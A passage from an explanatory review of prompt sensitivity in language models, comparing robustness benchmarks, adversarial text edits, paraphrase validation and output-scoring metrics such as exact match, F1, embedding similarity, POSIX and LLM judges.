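The second is an intervention in which Liu and Chu ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from an equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 at three quarters. The difference fell in every model and dataset. This shows that, as expected, hidden states carry the effect of the wording to the output. It can't show that the distance between the states is responsible, because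 replacing the state also removes the difference in direction.

The account does fit one pattern from Brittlebench, which found that noisy text usually did more damage than paraphrase. In most of Liu and Chu's comparisons, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by spacing, punctuation and case changes, and then by paraphrases that replaced a few words. Liu and Chu attribute this to typos breaking up familiar tokens, while their paraphrases left most tokens intact.

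To test beyond multiple choice, they used instructions from the Alpaca dataset but scored only the last token of the reference response. Their account therefore covers only a shift in a single prediction, and they leave generation over many steps to future work.

### The interaction account

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look at combinations of input words instead. Their example is "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Neither word means this alone, so the effect belongs to the pair. They measure such effects by masking words and recording the model's score *v*, the log odds of the correct next token. For a pair of words, the interaction is

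*I*(green, hand) = *v*(both) − *v*(green only) − *v*(hand only) + *v*(neither)

If these four scores were 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, the interaction would be 1.5. Interactions among larger sets of words are calculated with the same kind of alternating sum. The interactions always add up to the model's score, but this is true of any function, so it doesn't show that the model works by combining words in this way. The strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the scores closely, which is more informative.

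Qin and colleagues then made small formatting changes, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". One question asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer changed from dogs to chickens.

When a formatting change altered the answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign, and fewer than 7% kept both their sign and approximate size. In the individual cases that Qin and colleagues examined where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions were still unstable, so a model can change a lot internally and still produce the same label.

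It is less clear that unstable interactions cause prompt sensitivity. The interactions add up to the score, so if the score changes, some of them must change too. They are therefore a detailed breakdown of the change rather than a separate cause of it. To show that a particular interaction was responsible, an experiment would have to hold it steady and check whether the answer still changed.

Qin and colleagues also averaged the relative change in strong interactions into a sensitivity score from 0 to 2. Across 50 downloadable models, it ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally scored lower. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, generally scored higher than models that use all of them. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the score within the same model,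 which is causal evidence that examples reduce sensitivity by this measure. The comparisons of size and architecture are weaker evidence because those models also differ in other ways. In all these comparisons, lower scores came mainly from more stable interactions among a few words, while interactions among many words remained the most unstable.

The researchers repeated the analysis on Dolly-15k, a dataset of instructions that includes open questions, brainstorming and summarisation. In one prompt, the model has to identify which characters from a list are "bald or balding". A paraphrase changes this to "losing their hair or bald", and another version keeps the same words but reorders the instruction. Measuring every interaction among *n* words takes 2ⁿ masked versions of the prompt, so they grouped the important words into 13 units, which still required 8,192 versions.

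The main patterns also held for open-ended prompts, in tests mostly on the Llama-2 family. But the score was still based on the probability of a target token, so the experiment did not test whether the complete responses got worse.

The two accounts also disagree about hidden states. Qin and colleagues compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned version had the lower interaction score in almost every pair, but its hidden states moved a shorter distance in only nine of the 15. They conclude that distance is a poor guide to sensitivity. This is a good reason not to use distance alone, but it doesn't refute Liu and Chu, whose limit multiplies distance by the gradient.

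### When different text is a worse answer

Most ways of changing a text leave it about as good as before, so the ease with which long outputs diverge doesn't show that generation is less robust than classification.

Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote identical text in the two number formats for only 26.2% of HumanEval problems, but its programs had the same test outcome on 97.6%. The model solves about half of the benchmark, so the matching outcomes aren't all failures.

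Its results on GSM8K were much less stable. Switching from BF16 to FP16 changed whether the answer was correct on 19 of 100 problems. Nine were correct only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so overall accuracy barely moved, from 27% to 28%. Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 66% using its normal chat format, and the switch changed correctness on only 2% of problems. How much harm diverging text does depends on the model and the task.

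How much a changed token matters also depends on which token it is. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) found that when the conditioning prompt changes, the largest shifts in token probability are mostly in discourse markers and other easily replaced words. Many of these changes would make no difference to a reader. But Du and colleagues found that digits were eight times as common among flipped tokens as their overall frequency would predict, and a changed digit can make a solution wrong.

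In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the argument that a model with a 1% error rate per token would get a 100-token answer entirely right only 37% of the time. They argue that errors are correlated and that a small share of tokens, perhaps 5% to 10%, accounts for most of the risk. If only nine tokens in a 100-token answer mattered and each had a 1% chance of changing, the chance of a consequential change would be about 9%, compared with 63% if all 100 mattered. That is still well above the 1% for a single label. However, their model combines other people's findings, and nobody has measured all its terms on one benchmark.

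A model can also recover after its output diverges. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, two thirds of the diverged outputs later shared a run of eight tokens with the original, although their conclusions could still differ. Chain-of-thought reasoning gives a model more chances to correct a mistake, which may be why it slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's losses in Brittlebench despite adding many more tokens that could differ.

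A model can also become more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes as self-conditioning. Limiting how much of its history the model could see improved its performance, while asking it to check its work did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), earlier research found that a thinking mode removes this effect, but also that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation. An edit that causes an early mistake could therefore harm the output much more than one that changes a word near the end of it.

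## Why robustness tests have mostly used classification tasks

Finding out whether a prompt edit made an answer worse requires judging the answers from before and after the edit. A program can judge labels by comparing two strings, but judging a page of text takes a careful reader. For most of the field's history, researchers have therefore tested robustness on tasks where comparing strings is enough.

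### What a fixed label supplies

Suppose a classifier *f* reads a review *x* whose correct label is *y*, and a researcher edits the review to get *x*′. If the edit preserves the meaning, *y* is still correct, so nobody has to write a new reference answer. The classifier's output has changed if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*).

*TCAB*, the Text Classification Attack Benchmark (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), defines a successful attack by this inequality. An attack here is a program that searches for a small edit that changes the label. Checking each candidate edit takes only one more run of the classifier, so the program can try many. TCAB allowed up to 500 queries per text.

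Summary scores are just as simple. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, define the attack success rate as the share of test items for which the attack achieves its goal. Robust accuracy is the share of items that the model labels correctly under every edit in an allowed set *S*(*x*):

Robust accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ min_{x′ ∈ S(xᵢ)} 1[*f*(*x*′) = *y*ᵢ]

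This is the worst-case score applied to labels, where the bracket is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. If the attack targets only items the model originally got right, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy times one minus the attack's success rate.

TCAB's three classifiers averaged about 92.3% accuracy on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The TextFooler attack succeeded on 94% of its attempts on this dataset, leaving a robust accuracy of about 5.5%.

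That figure was computed without a human reader, and it is far too pessimistic. Another TCAB attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The classifier correctly switched from negative to positive, but the program recorded a successful attack. Asthana and colleagues had people label 5,581 of the edited texts, and the original label still applied to only 51% of the sentiment examples and 81% of the abuse-detection examples. If TextFooler's edits were typical of the sentiment attacks, only about half of its successes were real, and robust accuracy could be as high as 48%. A fixed label makes it easy to detect a change in the classifier's output, but somebody still has to check that the edit preserved the meaning.

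### From edited sentences to edited instructions

In their 2022 paper on the TCAB benchmark, Asthana and colleagues trace attacks on text classifiers back to spammers who were evading filters nearly 20 years earlier. Free toolkits had since made such attacks easy to run, and TCAB contained 1.5 million successful ones across six datasets, all of them for classification tasks. TCAB's main purpose was to help identify which attack had produced a text, but its size shows how many attacks could be scored automatically.

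A year earlier, Wang, Xu and colleagues built a smaller and more careful test in *Adversarial GLUE* (2021). They applied 14 attack methods to five fixed-label tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. The tasks were sentiment analysis, spotting duplicate questions, and three that involved judging whether one sentence follows from or answers another.

About 90% of the automatically generated examples failed human review because their meaning had changed or they misled the reviewers too. On the examples that passed, the average score of the model ELECTRA fell from 93.16 to 41.69. The researchers had kept only edits that fooled several other models, so this drop doesn't represent the effect of ordinary rewording.

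They also left out CoLA, GLUE's grammar task, because it lacked a well-defined automatic attack. The difficulty is that an edit to a sentence can change whether it is grammatical.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, avoided this problem by editing the instruction and leaving the sample alone. A typo in an instruction such as "decide whether this sentence is grammatical" doesn't change the correct answer for any sentence, so they could include CoLA. Their edits included typos, synonyms, irrelevant additions and prompts translated into English from six other languages.

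PromptRobust also went beyond classification, covering eight tasks and 13 datasets that included reading comprehension, translation and mathematics. But five of the tasks and nine of the datasets had fixed labels, and these made up about 92% of the pairs of edited prompts and samples. The other four datasets had reference answers. None of the tasks was like writing an email or giving advice, where many different responses would be acceptable.

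To combine such different tasks, Zhu and colleagues used a performance drop rate:

Drop rate = 1 − (total score with the edited prompt) / (total score with the original prompt)

The drop rate is the fall in score divided by the original score, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% is a drop rate of 25%. For translation, the score was BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with a reference translation. The same drop rate can mean different things on different tasks. If an edit reduces a model with 90% accuracy to guessing between two labels, the model will still be right about half the time, so its drop rate is about 44%. A translation made of random words scores close to zero, so its drop rate is near 100%.

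### Why free text was harder to include

Wang and colleagues wrote in *ReCode* (2022) that most robustness research concerned classification because evaluating generated text is "highly subjective and is usually hard to quantify". They chose to study code generation because a program can be run to see if it works.

Lu and colleagues went further: "Measuring (or even defining) sensitivity in open-ended generation can be challenging." Their own measure shows why. It is called the variation ratio, and for an original input and *n* altered ones it is

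*s* = 1 − *f*ₘ / (*n* + 1)

where *f*ₘ is the number of times the most common output appears. If a model labels five versions of a review "positive" four times and "negative" once, *s* is 0.2. If it writes five good summaries in five different wordings, the most common output appears once and *s* is 0.8, the highest possible value for five outputs. The formula would rate five excellent summaries as more erratic than a classifier that contradicts itself.

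Five of Lu and colleagues' six datasets were classification or multiple choice. The sixth was GSM8K, where each worked solution ends in a number, so they could apply the variation ratio to the final numbers and ignore the rest of the text. As in classification, higher sensitivity went with lower accuracy.

This is a sensible compromise, and many later studies have adopted it. The model still has to generate a long sequence and is unlikely to guess the right number. But only the last few characters are scored, so a muddled solution passes if it happens to reach the right number, and a slip in the last line fails an otherwise clear explanation. GSM8K results also provide little evidence about tasks that have no single right answer, such as summarising a review.

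### The balance in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still rely heavily on fixed options. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of factual questions and three of opinion questions, and made the model pick an option in all six. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) reports its own experiments on six classification-type datasets. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) used two sets of trivia-style questions with free but checkable answers. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) describes SCORE, which tests consistency on two exam collections and a set of mathematics problems.

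The table shows the number of datasets in these four studies and in two from earlier sections. AGIEval, one of SCORE's exam collections, is classed as multiple choice.

| Study | Fixed options | Free answer with a reference or tests | No single reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| SCORE | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *Flaw or Artifact?* | 3 | 3 | 0 |
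| Brittlebench | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, own tests | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Kamal and colleagues | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 8 | 0 |

About 74% of the datasets have fixed options, compared with 69% in PromptRobust. The selection is small and not exhaustive, and some datasets appear more than once. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also analysed existing results from ToRR, a 2025 benchmark of ten table-reasoning datasets that are mostly generative. Including all ten would lower the share to about 56%. Other specialised work would raise it again. For example, *Promptception* (2025) used multiple-choice benchmarks to test models that read images as well as text.

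Some robustness tests do include open-ended tasks, such as the creative writing among Xie and colleagues' 12,000 instructions. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) criticises earlier reliability studies for ignoring how much a model's generated summaries can vary, and calls for evaluations that account for it. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) brings worst-case scoring to factual question answering. It takes questions that a model originally answered correctly and counts an error if any of five equivalent paraphrases produces a wrong answer. Even stronger models fail on many of these questions. So researchers can now test free answers, but they still mostly choose questions with an answer key.

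### Four meanings of "harder"

People who say that generation is harder to make robust than classification could mean that robustness is harder to define, measure, train for or prove.

Defining robustness for free text means deciding which differences between outputs matter. The choices vary widely among the attacks on generation that Li and colleagues survey. One attack is meant to produce an output that shares no words with the original, another to produce an output that contains chosen words, and another to make a translation system produce hardly any translation. The two summaries of the kettle review came close to meeting the first goal, even though both were accurate.

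Even if everyone agreed that a summary must contain no false statements, somebody would still have to check every summary. Grading mistakes add up when a model must succeed on every version of a prompt. A grader that wrongly rejects 5% of good summaries, independently each time, would reject at least one of ten good summaries about 40% of the time. Code largely avoids the problems of defining and checking correctness, because its tests do both.

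Training for robustness is also harder with generation than with classification. In a task with two labels, a training program can compare the probability of "positive" under two wordings of a prompt and penalise the difference. For summarisation, it can't list every possible summary, and if it penalised every difference in the text, it would also penalise harmless variation.

Some robustness guarantees for classifiers work by taking a majority vote over the labels given to many altered copies of an input, then showing that no allowed edit could change the majority label. This may not work for summarization, because the model may write a different summary for each copy, leaving no majority.

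These are all difficulties for researchers, and none of them shows that models fail more often when they generate text. Experiments are needed to test that.

### The case against a blanket claim

In multiple-choice tests, a model may favour an option because of its position or letter, a weakness that free answers don't share. Kamal and colleagues measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that received the most common answer. On factual questions, consistency was 0.938 when they paraphrased the instruction but 0.485 when they reordered the options.

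The second figure may exaggerate the problem. When the researchers replaced "A" with "1", they mapped the answers back before comparing them. When they shuffled the options, they tracked where the correct one went, but their account of the scoring doesn't mention mapping the answers back to their original positions. If the program compared only letters, a model that always chose the same content would be scored as inconsistent.

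Scoring can also make models look fragile on multiple-choice questions. *Flaw or Artifact?* compared an LLM judge with a common shortcut, which ignores any written answer and counts the option the model gives the highest probability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the shortcut ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

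The shortcut also made the ranking of models unstable. The average rank correlation between templates was 0.15 to 0.42 on the three multiple-choice benchmarks. On MATH, where models write free answers, it was 0.96 even without a judge, because the scoring program recognised equivalent mathematical expressions. Free answers with a good checker were therefore easier to score reliably than four-option multiple-choice answers with a bad one, although the multiple-choice figures are rough because they come from only four models.

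The way a model's label is read can also affect test results. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) scored models on their label probabilities and on the answers they wrote. The written answers were consistent but less accurate when prompts gave full instructions, and much worse, often no better than chance, when prompts were minimal.

Free text can also change in harmless ways. In Du and colleagues' rounding experiment, most of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's programs changed, but nearly all kept the same test results.

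The fairest evidence comes from testing both kinds of task on the same models, which PromptRobust allows for four models. The table shows the average drop rate on its nine classification datasets and on its other four datasets.

| Model | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 13% | 14% |
| UL2 | 5% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 9% |

Generation did worse than classification for every model, but the gap was large only for UL2. Mathematics had the largest drop of the four generation datasets for every model except GPT-4, so part of the gap may reflect the difficulty of reasoning. GPT-4's measured drops are probably too small, because Zhu and colleagues tested it on prompts they had designed to make ChatGPT fail.

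Averages over all of PromptRobust's models make classification look much more fragile than generation because two weak models, Vicuna and Llama 2, count only towards the classification results. They lost 69% and 51% on classification, but the researchers left them out of the generation results because their output on those tasks was meaningless.

In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) compared eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and on open-ended instructions from Alpaca. Their index, which is higher for more sensitive models, measures how much the log probability of a model's response to one prompt changes under an equivalent prompt. They divide the change by the number of tokens in the response and average over all pairs of prompts.

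| Edit | MMLU, average | Alpaca, average | Models more sensitive on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 0.15 | 0.26 | 8 of 8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.22 | 0.38 | 7 of 8 |
| Changes of template | 1.24 | 0.20 | 0 of 8 |

Which task looks more fragile therefore depends on the edit, and also on the division by length. For a one-token answer, an index of 1.24 means that the answer's probability changed by a factor of about 3.5. For a 100-token response, an index of 0.38 means a total change of 38 in log probability, or a factor of about 3 × 10^16. Long answers would tend to look far less stable without the division, simply because they have more tokens, but dividing can hide a few important changes among many tokens whose probabilities barely changed. The index also doesn't measure the quality of the response, so it can't show which kind of task lost more quality.

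*Flaw or Artifact?* compares the correctness of multiple-choice and free answers across 12 prompt templates. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under every template. On average, correctness stayed the same across all templates for 73% of the multiple-choice questions and 74% of the free-answer questions. But the multiple-choice answers came from Gemma-2 and the free answers from GPT-4.1-mini, so a difference between the models could be hiding a difference between the tasks. The paper describes the variation as minimal, although correctness changed under at least one template for about a quarter of the questions.

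Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that robustness depends more on difficulty than on any general trait of the model. They ran nine models under 24 configurations, including paraphrases, noise and different temperatures, and counted an example as robust only if all the outputs agreed. Performance accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness. Performance and robustness were also strongly correlated, at 0.91, in ToRR's mostly generative datasets. If they are right, generation may often look fragile only because researchers have compared easy classification tasks with hard generation tasks.

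Accuracy and consistency are partly linked by definition, since a model that gets everything right must also be consistent. The researchers compared their results with a baseline in which every configuration fails independently. On IMDB film reviews, the baseline predicts agreement on 33% to 54% of examples, while actual agreement was 81% to 94%. But this baseline is a weak standard, because any model whose errors cluster on hard questions would easily beat it, as would Model A, which always fails the same two tasks out of ten.

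Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that two models with similar performance can differ widely in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were only one point apart in performance, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the examples and the smaller one on 56%. This is a good reason to keep measuring robustness, although the researchers suggest putting less effort into it because it will improve along with performance.

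## Setting up a test: equivalent prompts and comparable outputs

In a robustness test, a researcher gives a model two or more versions of a prompt and compares the outputs. The researcher has to decide whether the versions mean the same thing and whether one output is worse than another. A mistake in either decision can make a good model look brittle.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, describe such a mistake in an early version of their benchmark, which tests LLM judges. Most instructions told the model to answer YES if a text was accurate, but one asked whether the text contained factual errors, so the right answer for an accurate text was NO. The scoring program expected the same word both times, so it counted a model that got both right as contradicting itself. The clue to the mistake was that every model seemed to change its verdict at almost the same rate, whereas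 real brittleness should vary from model to model.

### Equivalent for which task?

A shop that sorts its reviews by topic might use this prompt for the kettle review: "Summarise this review briefly by choosing one topic: kitchen, clothing or books." If the prompt instead begins "Give the main point of this review by choosing one topic", the right answer is still "kitchen". The two instructions are equivalent for this task because the answer must be one of the listed topics, and the same topic is right under either wording.

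Without the list, the difference matters. "The lid came loose" is a good response to "Give the main point of this review", but a poor summary, because it leaves out the refused return and everything the buyer liked. A tester who graded both outputs as summaries would record a failure, even though the model followed the prompt both times.

*Generation Space Size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's generation space as, roughly, the range of meanings that a correct output could have. This space might contain one item for a trivia question and an unlimited number for a poem. A rewording is safe if it leaves the space unchanged. "Write an email to Dan" has a smaller space than "Write an email", so neither is a safe rewording of the other. Two spaces of similar size can still contain different meanings, as with a request for a poem about the moon and a request for one about the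 sun, which allow about the same variety.

Published test sets contain pairs that fail this standard. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, the question "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" becomes "At which geographical location do the Blue and White Niles meet". The model answered the second version with "Sudan's confluence", which was marked wrong because the answer key still listed Khartoum, even though the new wording no longer asks for a city and so allows more reasonable answers. Another pair in the same paper is sound and shows a real failure. Both versions ask which actor played Newman in *Seinfeld*, but the model named Wayne Knight for one and wrote "Jerry Seinfeld co-star" for the other.

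### Where the other versions come from

The easiest way to get new versions is to have a program apply fixed rules. To make typos, Chatterjee and colleagues pick one, two, four or eight tokens in a question, then add, drop, swap or replace a letter in each. A replacement letter has to be next to the original on the keyboard. Five random runs at each of the four levels give 20 misspelled versions. The tester controls exactly how much noise is added and can make thousands of prompts with little effort. But the rules don't account for meaning, so an edit can change the question. For example, swapping two neighbouring letters turns "causal" into "casual".

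People write better paraphrases because they can see which details a request depends on, but writing them takes a lot of work. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) covers 53,966 benchmark questions, which its researchers considered far too many to paraphrase by hand. They had a language model write five alternatives for each question, then validated the results. Testers can also reduce the work by rewording only the instruction and reusing it with many items. The current version of JudgeSense has 880 items but only 20 instructions, which form 40 pairs, so a reader could check every pair in an afternoon.

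Large tests now usually use model-written paraphrases, which sound more natural than rule-generated ones and cost much less than human-written ones. However, the model can drop or add a condition, answer the question instead of rewording it, or refuse. In the 53,966-question study, the model declined to paraphrase 31 questions, mostly because of explicit language.

A fourth approach is to search for edits that break the model, as the attacks in TCAB do. This finds worse cases than the other methods, but it also favours edits that change the meaning, because changing a review's meaning can easily change its label. Replacing "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" is an example. Edits found by search therefore need the strictest checks that the meaning has stayed the same.

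Those checks have given very different results. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack, people compared 200 edited texts with the originals, scoring a similar meaning 1, an ambiguous case 0.5 and a different meaning 0. The average was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for a set of sentence pairs. When Asthana and colleagues tested edits from several attacks, only about half of the sentiment examples kept their original label, which is an easier standard than keeping the full meaning. The attacks, texts and raters differed between the two studies, so a tester can't assume that one study's pass rate applies to another's edits.

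It also helps to ask raters more than one question. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) separates four questions: whether the label still applies, whether readers suspect a computer altered the text, whether the text is clear, and whether it keeps its original meaning. "The acting is enthusiastic" is clear and doesn't look computer-altered, but it no longer has its original label or meaning.

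People can also search for damaging edits. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants fooled a classifier about half the time by changing individual words. They needed 10.9 attempts on average, while some automated attacks needed thousands. They also introduced fewer grammatical errors than most of the attacks did.

Paraphrases and realistic typos are the better starting point for testing ordinary use. Results from a search measure something different, so they belong in a separate column.

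### Checking that the request survived

Faghih and colleagues provide a fairly complete procedure. GPT-4.1-mini writes the paraphrases, some with a change of structure and some with a change of style. A program then removes near-copies by calculating

overlap = (number of shared words) / (number of words in the shorter text)

and keeping only paraphrases that score below 0.8. GPT-4.1-mini next checks whether each survivor asks for exactly the same information as the original. Finally, a smaller model trained to recognise entailment, meaning whether one text follows from another, has to give a score of at least 0.75 in both directions.

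The second direction matters because a paraphrase can lose a condition. Someone who asks for a river in Brazil is asking for a river, but the reverse isn't necessarily true, so a check in only one direction could accept "Name a river" as a paraphrase of "Name a river in Brazil".

Human annotators looked at about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the procedure on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. The procedure's main weakness is that GPT-4.1-mini both writes and checks the paraphrases, so if it misinterprets a question while paraphrasing, it may well repeat the error when checking. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) uses nearly the same procedure but with GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini as the checkers. They must also judge whether the two questions "admit the same answer", which is close to the right test for generation. For an open-ended request, the prompts would have to admit the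 same *set* of answers.

Simple programs can catch some errors that these models might miss. Bellibatlu and colleagues now check automatically that both instructions in a pair allow the same labels, that YES means the same thing in each, that both use the vocabulary of the task, and that they aren't near-duplicates. These checks would have caught the mistake about factual errors, but they can't show that "factually correct" and "accurate" set the same standard. The researchers had no independent person or model judge the 40 pairs.

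Two prompts can have a high similarity score and still lead a model to different verdicts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions given to LLM judges and compared the embeddings of the different wordings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The average similarity was 0.93, where 1 is the maximum, but the judges' agreement across wordings, corrected for chance, ranged from 0 to 0.7. More similar prompts did not produce more agreement (the correlation was −0.11 and not statistically significant), although a strong correlation would have been hard to detect because nearly all the similarities fell between 0.92 and 0.95.

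Such a score can miss differences in meaning, as one of their pairs shows. The original instruction is to judge whether a response is "understandable", and the paraphrase is to judge whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal explanation could well be understandable without being easy to comprehend. Human annotators rated how closely the pairs matched in the evaluation they called for, and the average was 76 out of 100, which suggests that they noticed some differences too.

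The most direct check is to give both versions of a prompt to people and see whether their answers change. Li and colleagues classed reversing a list of labels as a neutral edit, but the reversal significantly shifted people's ratings of how offensive a text was. It is therefore fairer to compare the size of the model's shift with the human one than to expect no shift at all. The drawback is the price, which was £2,400 for testing ten prompts on each of two tasks, with ten people for each combination of prompt and text.

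### Comparing the outputs

Once the prompts are settled, the tester needs a way to compare the outputs. Some methods measure how different two outputs are, and others measure whether an output is good. It's easy to use the wrong kind, and only the second can show that an edit to the prompt made the output worse. Many methods can do either job, depending on whether they compare an output with another output or with a reference answer.

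**Exact match** scores 1 if two strings are identical, usually ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and 0 otherwise. It works well for labels, but it wrongly gives 0 if the correct answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years".

**Word overlap** gives partial credit. The common F1 version is

F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in output + words in reference)

*Flaw or Artifact?* points out that "Fifty years" would still score only 0.5 against "50 years". On longer texts, the measure can score a false output higher than a true one. The first kettle summary was "Quick, attractive kettle, but the lid came loose within two weeks and the shop refused a return." It has 14 words, not counting "a" and "the". The accurate alternative, "The buyer liked the kettle until its lid worked loose, and then could not return it", also has 14 and shares five of them with the first summary, so its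 F1 is 0.36. The false one, "The lid came loose, but the shop took the kettle back", has eight words and shares six, so its F1 is 0.55.

**Embedding similarity** handles synonyms better. An embedding model converts each output into a vector, and a program computes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Two outputs score 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction. "Fifty years" and "50 years" would probably score as close. But embeddings capture subject matter as well as claims, so "the shop refused a return" can also score close to "the shop accepted a return", even though that is the most important difference in the summary for a buyer.

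**Likelihood-based indices** look at the model's probabilities instead of the meaning of its text. In POSIX, Chatterjee and colleagues take *N* equivalent prompts *x*₁ to *x*_N and the response *y*ⱼ that the model gave to each. They then compute how probable each response would have been under every other prompt:

ψ = 1/(*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*L*ⱼ) × |log P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) − log P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)|

*L*ⱼ is the number of tokens in the response. Suppose there are two prompts. The first response has 10 tokens, and its log probability is −5 under its own prompt and −9 under the other, a change of 0.4 per token. The second has 8 tokens, and its log probability is −6 under its own prompt and −8 under the other, a change of 0.25 per token. The index ψ for this pair is the average of the two changes, 0.325. POSIX for a dataset is the average of ψ over all its sets of prompts.

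The index can be high even when the outputs are identical. If a model answers "B" under both wordings, with a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.5 under the other, ψ is about 0.59, well above the average of 0.22 for paraphrased multiple-choice questions. Chatterjee and colleagues intend this, because the model's confidence has changed. The change would matter to someone who samples answers, but someone using greedy decoding would see no difference.

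POSIX also penalises harmless changes of wording in a response. On the open-ended Alpaca instructions, the instruction-tuned version of each of the four base models tested was more sensitive to paraphrases than the base model itself. Llama-2-7b's score rose from 0.25 to 0.66 with tuning. Tuning may have made these models more brittle, or it may have led them to favour one phrasing so strongly under each prompt that any other became very improbable, however good it was. The index can't distinguish between these because it doesn't measure whether a response is right.

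The method also takes a lot of computation. With an original prompt and 20 variants, each question requires 420 comparisons between a response and a prompt that didn't produce it, and the number grows with the square of the number of prompts. The tester also needs access to the model's probability for any given text, which many commercial services don't allow.

**Executable tests** evaluate an output by what it does. For code, a program runs the model's function on chosen inputs and checks the results. These tests can miss bugs that the chosen inputs don't trigger. Suppose the task is to detect whether all numbers in a list are different, and the tests are 1, 5, 7, 9 (True) and 1, 5, 5, 9 (False). A function that compares only neighbouring numbers passes both but wrongly returns True for 5, 1, 5.

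Math answers can be checked in much the same way. A program extracts the final answer, simplifies it and checks whether it equals the reference, so it treats 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. This fails if the model doesn't mark its final answer in the expected way, because the program then has nothing to extract.

**LLM judges** are the most flexible option. The tester gives another language model the question, the output and usually a reference answer or a list of criteria, and asks for a verdict. A judge can accept "Fifty years", notice that the shop did not accept the return, and assess a story that has no reference answer. But its instructions can make it miss flaws. *Flaw or Artifact?* tells its judge to consider only the final answer, so a correct answer reached through nonsensical reasoning would pass. Rewording the judge's instructions may also change its verdict.

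### When variation is wanted

Whether variation in outputs is a fault depends on how open-ended the request is, but the methods that measure difference all count it as one. A model should give the same answer to "What is the fastest land animal?" however a user phrases the question, while it can reasonably answer "horse" to one phrasing of "Name a land animal" and "badger" to another.

Too little variation can also be a failure. Yu and colleagues write the relationship as

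|G_m(*p*)| = |G_t(*p*)| + ε_m(*p*)

where |G_t| is the size of the range of correct outputs for prompt *p*, |G_m| is the size of the range that the model would actually produce, and ε_m is the error. A positive error on a factual question means that the model is making up a variety of wrong answers. A negative error on a creative request means that it keeps producing much the same thing. If a model wrote the same poem for every version of "Write a poem", a consistency measure would give it a perfect score, though a user who wanted ideas would be right to complain.

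If a program could measure how open-ended a request is, it could set the tolerance accordingly. Yu and colleagues tested several such measures, most of which used ten sampled outputs per prompt, on 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one was clearly more open-ended than the other. The most successful was EigenScore, which converts the outputs into embeddings and calculates how widely they spread (the logarithm of the determinant of their covariance matrix). Its best variant ordered between 60% and 75% of the pairs correctly, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

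That isn't reliable enough to set the rules of a test, so for now a tester has to decide by hand which properties of the output must stay fixed. A summary of the kettle review, for example, might have to be one sentence long, make no false claims, and mention both the lid and the refused return. The vocabulary, the order, and the choice between "quick" and "attractive" can vary freely.

### How much sensitivity comes from the scoring

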